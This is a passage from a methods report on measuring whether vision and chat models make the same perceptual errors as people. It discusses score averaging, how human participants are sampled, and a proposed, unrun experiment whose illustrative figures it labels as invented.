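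Noise could explain some of the disagreement, because two unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even if they capture the same thing. If each had a reliability of 0.5, their correlation would be at most about 0.5. But noise alone could reduce perfect agreement to 0.198 only if typical reliability were about 0.2, which would make the measures nearly useless. The more likely explanation, which Ahlert and colleagues prefer, is that human-likeness has several dimensions and a model can be high on one and low on another.

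It is therefore unclear what an average of such measures means. In Brain-Score's average, behavioural scores varied more between models than neural scores did, so they had more influence on the ranking. Behavioural scores explained 95% of the variation in the overall score, and neural scores explained 33% (these shares overlap). The two models with the highest overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores. The 2018 paper had warned that a plain average might give too little weight to scores with a small spread.

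Ahlert and colleagues tried two alternatives. Rescaling every measure to have the same spread gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original, but a model's score then depends on which other models are in the comparison. Averaging each model's ranks across the measures gave a correlation of only 0.47, and it discards the size of the differences between models. At 0.47 many models must change places, although the paper describes the changes as not "dramatic". A benchmark can avoid choosing between these averages by publishing the separate scores.

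### Predicting errors under a new limit

Engineers can't test every kind of fog, glare and hurried glance, so they want a good score on one condition, such as blur, to predict human-like errors in untested conditions. The evidence for this is mixed. Training on strong blur raised networks' error consistency with people on other kinds of distortion too. But the ranking of model families changed between mild and severe distortion, and rankings on different grouping tasks were only loosely related. Klein and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results with noise and blur apply to other distortions or to intact pictures.

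A proper test would rank a set of models by their scores under one perceptual limit, predict their ranking under another, and only then collect the human data for the second limit. The prediction should also do better than one based on the models' accuracy alone. With ten models, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be at least about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

People may make different errors under different viewing conditions. If the pictures they miss at a glance differ from those they miss in peripheral vision, a model that matches their errors at a glance should miss different pictures in peripheral vision. Researchers therefore have to measure how consistent people's errors are across conditions before they interpret a model's results.

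### Who the humans are

Some researchers test a few people for hours in a laboratory, while others test hundreds online for a few minutes each. Klein and colleagues, for example, tested people in a dark cabin with a chin rest that fixed the viewing distance. With thousands of trials per person, researchers can compare a model with each individual. But when there are only a few people, one or two unusual ones can shift the result. Klein and colleagues found marked differences in accuracy between observers, probably because some were more alert or motivated.

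A large online sample better represents how people in general answer, including how often they choose each wrong label. But the experimenter can't control the lighting, the distance from the screen or where people look. A picture that is 10 degrees from the centre of gaze for one person may be 6 degrees away for someone who sits further back, so peripheral vision is hard to study online.

Researchers who test people online also have to remove careless answers, and how they do this can change what the "human" result represents. Zuo, Kayan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Models for 3D Vision*, asked people and chat models the same multiple-choice questions, such as which of two marked points in a street scene was further away. They tested between 109 and 449 people per task, gave each question to three of them, and counted an answer only if all three agreed.

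Keeping only the questions on which all participants agree filters out carelessness, but also much of the ordinary variation between people. Suppose three people are each right on 80% of two-choice questions and their errors are unrelated. They will all agree on 52% of the questions, and more than 98% of those shared answers will be right. A model would then be compared with a "human" who is far more accurate than any of the three. The remaining data also can't be used to measure how closely people agree with each other, which is needed to set the human ceiling. It is better to mix in some very easy questions, exclude the people who often get them wrong, and keep every answer from everyone else.

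Participants' age, colour vision and culture can also affect the results. Young children made many of the same errors as adults on noisy pictures, so age may affect accuracy more than the pattern of errors. That result doesn't cover older adults, whose eyesight is often worse. Colour-blind people would fail many dot-pattern plates, but their errors wouldn't show how most people see the plates. Culture affects which objects are familiar and how people divide them into categories, so someone from a city without trams may call a tram a bus.

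A benchmark should record each participant's age, country, language and eyesight, and report agreement within groups as well as between them. If people agree more with their compatriots than with people from another country, there is no single human ceiling, and developers have to decide which group's errors they want a model's errors to resemble.

### A worked design: testing the people

The following design is original to this report, and nobody has run it. It tests whether a chat model that accepts images makes the same mistakes as people who see an object for a fraction of a second or at the edge of their vision. A team running it would adjust the numbers after a pilot.

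The team first writes down its prediction that crowding will lower people's accuracy at the edge of vision by at least 10 percentage points. If people don't show this loss, the display isn't producing crowding and there is no human effect for a model to match.

Next, the team takes 3,200 new photographs, so that no model can have trained on them. The photographs show eight things that are easy to find and photograph: dogs, cats, sheep, horses, cars, buses, bicycles and boats. Forty people online each label 400 photographs with no time limit, which gives five answers per photograph. The team keeps 2,400 of the photographs that all five people label correctly, so later mistakes should come from the limited view and not from ambiguous labels.

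The team will publish 400 of these as a development set, with people's answers. The other 2,000 will stay private, in two sets of 1,000 called A and B.

People see the photographs in two ways:

- Brief view: the photograph appears in the centre of the screen for a few hundredths of a second, followed by a mask.
- Peripheral view: the photograph appears for 100 ms, 8 degrees to the left or right of a central cross, with another photograph on either side of it. An eye tracker detects trials in which the person looks away from the cross, and the program repeats them later with a spare photograph.

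In both cases, people then choose one of eight labels and must guess if they are unsure. In the peripheral view, the neighbours always show two other categories from the list. The team can therefore count how often a wrong answer names a neighbour, which would be 29% of wrong answers if people chose wrong labels at random.

Eight people pilot the test with the development photographs. The team tries exposures of 17, 25, 33 and 50 ms for the brief view and four distances between neighbours for the peripheral view, then picks the settings at which people answer correctly about 75% of the time.

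Twenty-four people then take part in the main experiment. Half of them see set A briefly and set B peripherally, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody sees a private photograph under both limits, but each photograph receives 12 answers under each. Every person completes 2,800 trials:

- 2,000 with private photographs, 1,000 under each limit, in line with the recommended minimum for EC;
- 400 with development photographs;
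- 200 repeats, to measure how well people agree with themselves;
- 200 peripheral trials without neighbours, to measure the effect of crowding.

After the team has fixed its scoring rules, a laboratory in another country tests 12 new people in the same way. If the new group scores clearly below the original one, the original ceiling does not represent people in general. Differences in culture, equipment or instructions could explain the gap, and the team would have to exchange equipment and staff between the laboratories to find out which.

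### A worked design: testing the models

Current chat models will probably name almost all the clear photographs correctly. With so few errors, their error consistency (EC) with people would be close to 0, so comparing their usual answers with people's would reveal almost nothing. The team therefore reports each model's accuracy on clear photographs but measures shared errors on degraded ones.

The team approximates the peripheral view by passing the display through a simulation of peripheral vision at five strengths. It approximates the brief view by lowering the contrast and adding noise, also at five strengths. The approximation of brief viewing is much cruder because nobody knows what picture corresponds to a 25 ms glimpse. A mismatch under brief viewing would therefore be weaker evidence than one in the periphery.

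For each model, the team uses the development set to find the strength that brings accuracy closest to 75%, then tests the private photographs at that strength. This keeps unequal accuracy from limiting EC. But some models are then tested on more degraded photographs than others, so the results should include the strength used for each model.

The model gets the same question and eight labels as people, with the labels in a random order for each photograph, and has to choose one. The team reports refusals and answers outside the eight labels separately from errors such as mistaking a dog for a sheep. The team asks about each private photograph three times, with slightly different wording, and scores each run as a separate observer, because a majority answer would pool three runs and compare the result with individual people. The differences between runs show how far the score depends on wording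 and chance.

Three controls check the scoring:

- A network that sees only small patches, such as BagNet, should score low.
- A shuffled copy of each model shows how much of its score comes from accuracy and favourite answers.
- A simulated observer that copies 30% of one person's outcomes, and has the same accuracy as that person, should have an EC of about 0.30 with them.

Testing a commercial model means sending the private photographs to the company's servers, so the team should get a written agreement that the company won't keep them or train on them. The team should also replace some of the photographs every year. The human answers can stay on the team's own computers.

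The result is a profile with 95% intervals, which the team calculates by resampling both people and photographs. The figures below are invented to show how to read the profile.

| Measure | New people | Chat model | Patch network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC with the original group, brief view | 0.39 (0.34–0.44) | 0.21 (0.16–0.26) | 0.05 (0.00–0.10) |
| EC with the original group, peripheral view | 0.37 (0.32–0.42) | 0.20 (0.15–0.25) | 0.04 (−0.01–0.09) |
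| Misclassification agreement (MA), peripheral view | 0.30 (0.25–0.35) | 0.06 (0.01–0.11) | 0.02 (−0.03–0.07) |
| Accuracy lost to neighbours, in points | 18 (14–22) | 3 (0–6) | 4 (1–7) |

With these figures, the chat model would tend somewhat to fail on the same photographs as people under both limits. But in the periphery it would rarely give the same wrong answers as people, and neighbouring objects would hardly affect it. These last two rows show that the model does not have something like human peripheral vision, though someone who saw only the two EC scores might conclude that it did.

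If a model and a person are each 75% accurate and have an EC of 0.20, both would be wrong on about 100 of 1,000 photographs. That is a small sample for calculating MA for one pair, but comparing the model with all 24 people would give about 2,400 pairs of wrong labels.

To test predictive validity, the team ranks ten models by their scores on the brief view and records the ranking before looking at the peripheral data. It also checks whether the photographs that half of the people missed at a glance are the same ones the other half missed in peripheral vision. If they differ, brief viewing and peripheral vision need separate benchmarks.

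### What it would cost

| Stage | People | Trials each | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking labels online | 40 | 400 | 16,000 |
| Pilot | 8 | 800 | 6,400 |
| Main experiment | 24 | 2,800 | 67,200 |
| New group | 12 | 2,800 | 33,600 |
| Total | 84 | | 123,200 |

This is nearly one and a half times the size of the model-vs-human collection. Klein and colleagues fitted 5,760 trials into two visits of about two hours. Eye tracking slows each trial, so 2,800 trials would probably take about as long. Four hours each for 36 people, plus an hour and a half each for the eight in the pilot, comes to 156 hours. Paying participants €15 an hour would cost €2,340, so staff time and the new photographs would probably cost far more.

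Testing each model would take about 20,000 answers: 4,000 to choose the strength of degradation, 12,000 for the three runs on private photographs, and 4,000 for the clear views. Ten models would take about 200,000, more than the number of human trials. A smaller team could drop the brief view, whose substitute for the human limit is weaker, and keep the peripheral one. Each person would then do about half as many trials, but the team could no longer test whether scores carry over from one limit to the other.
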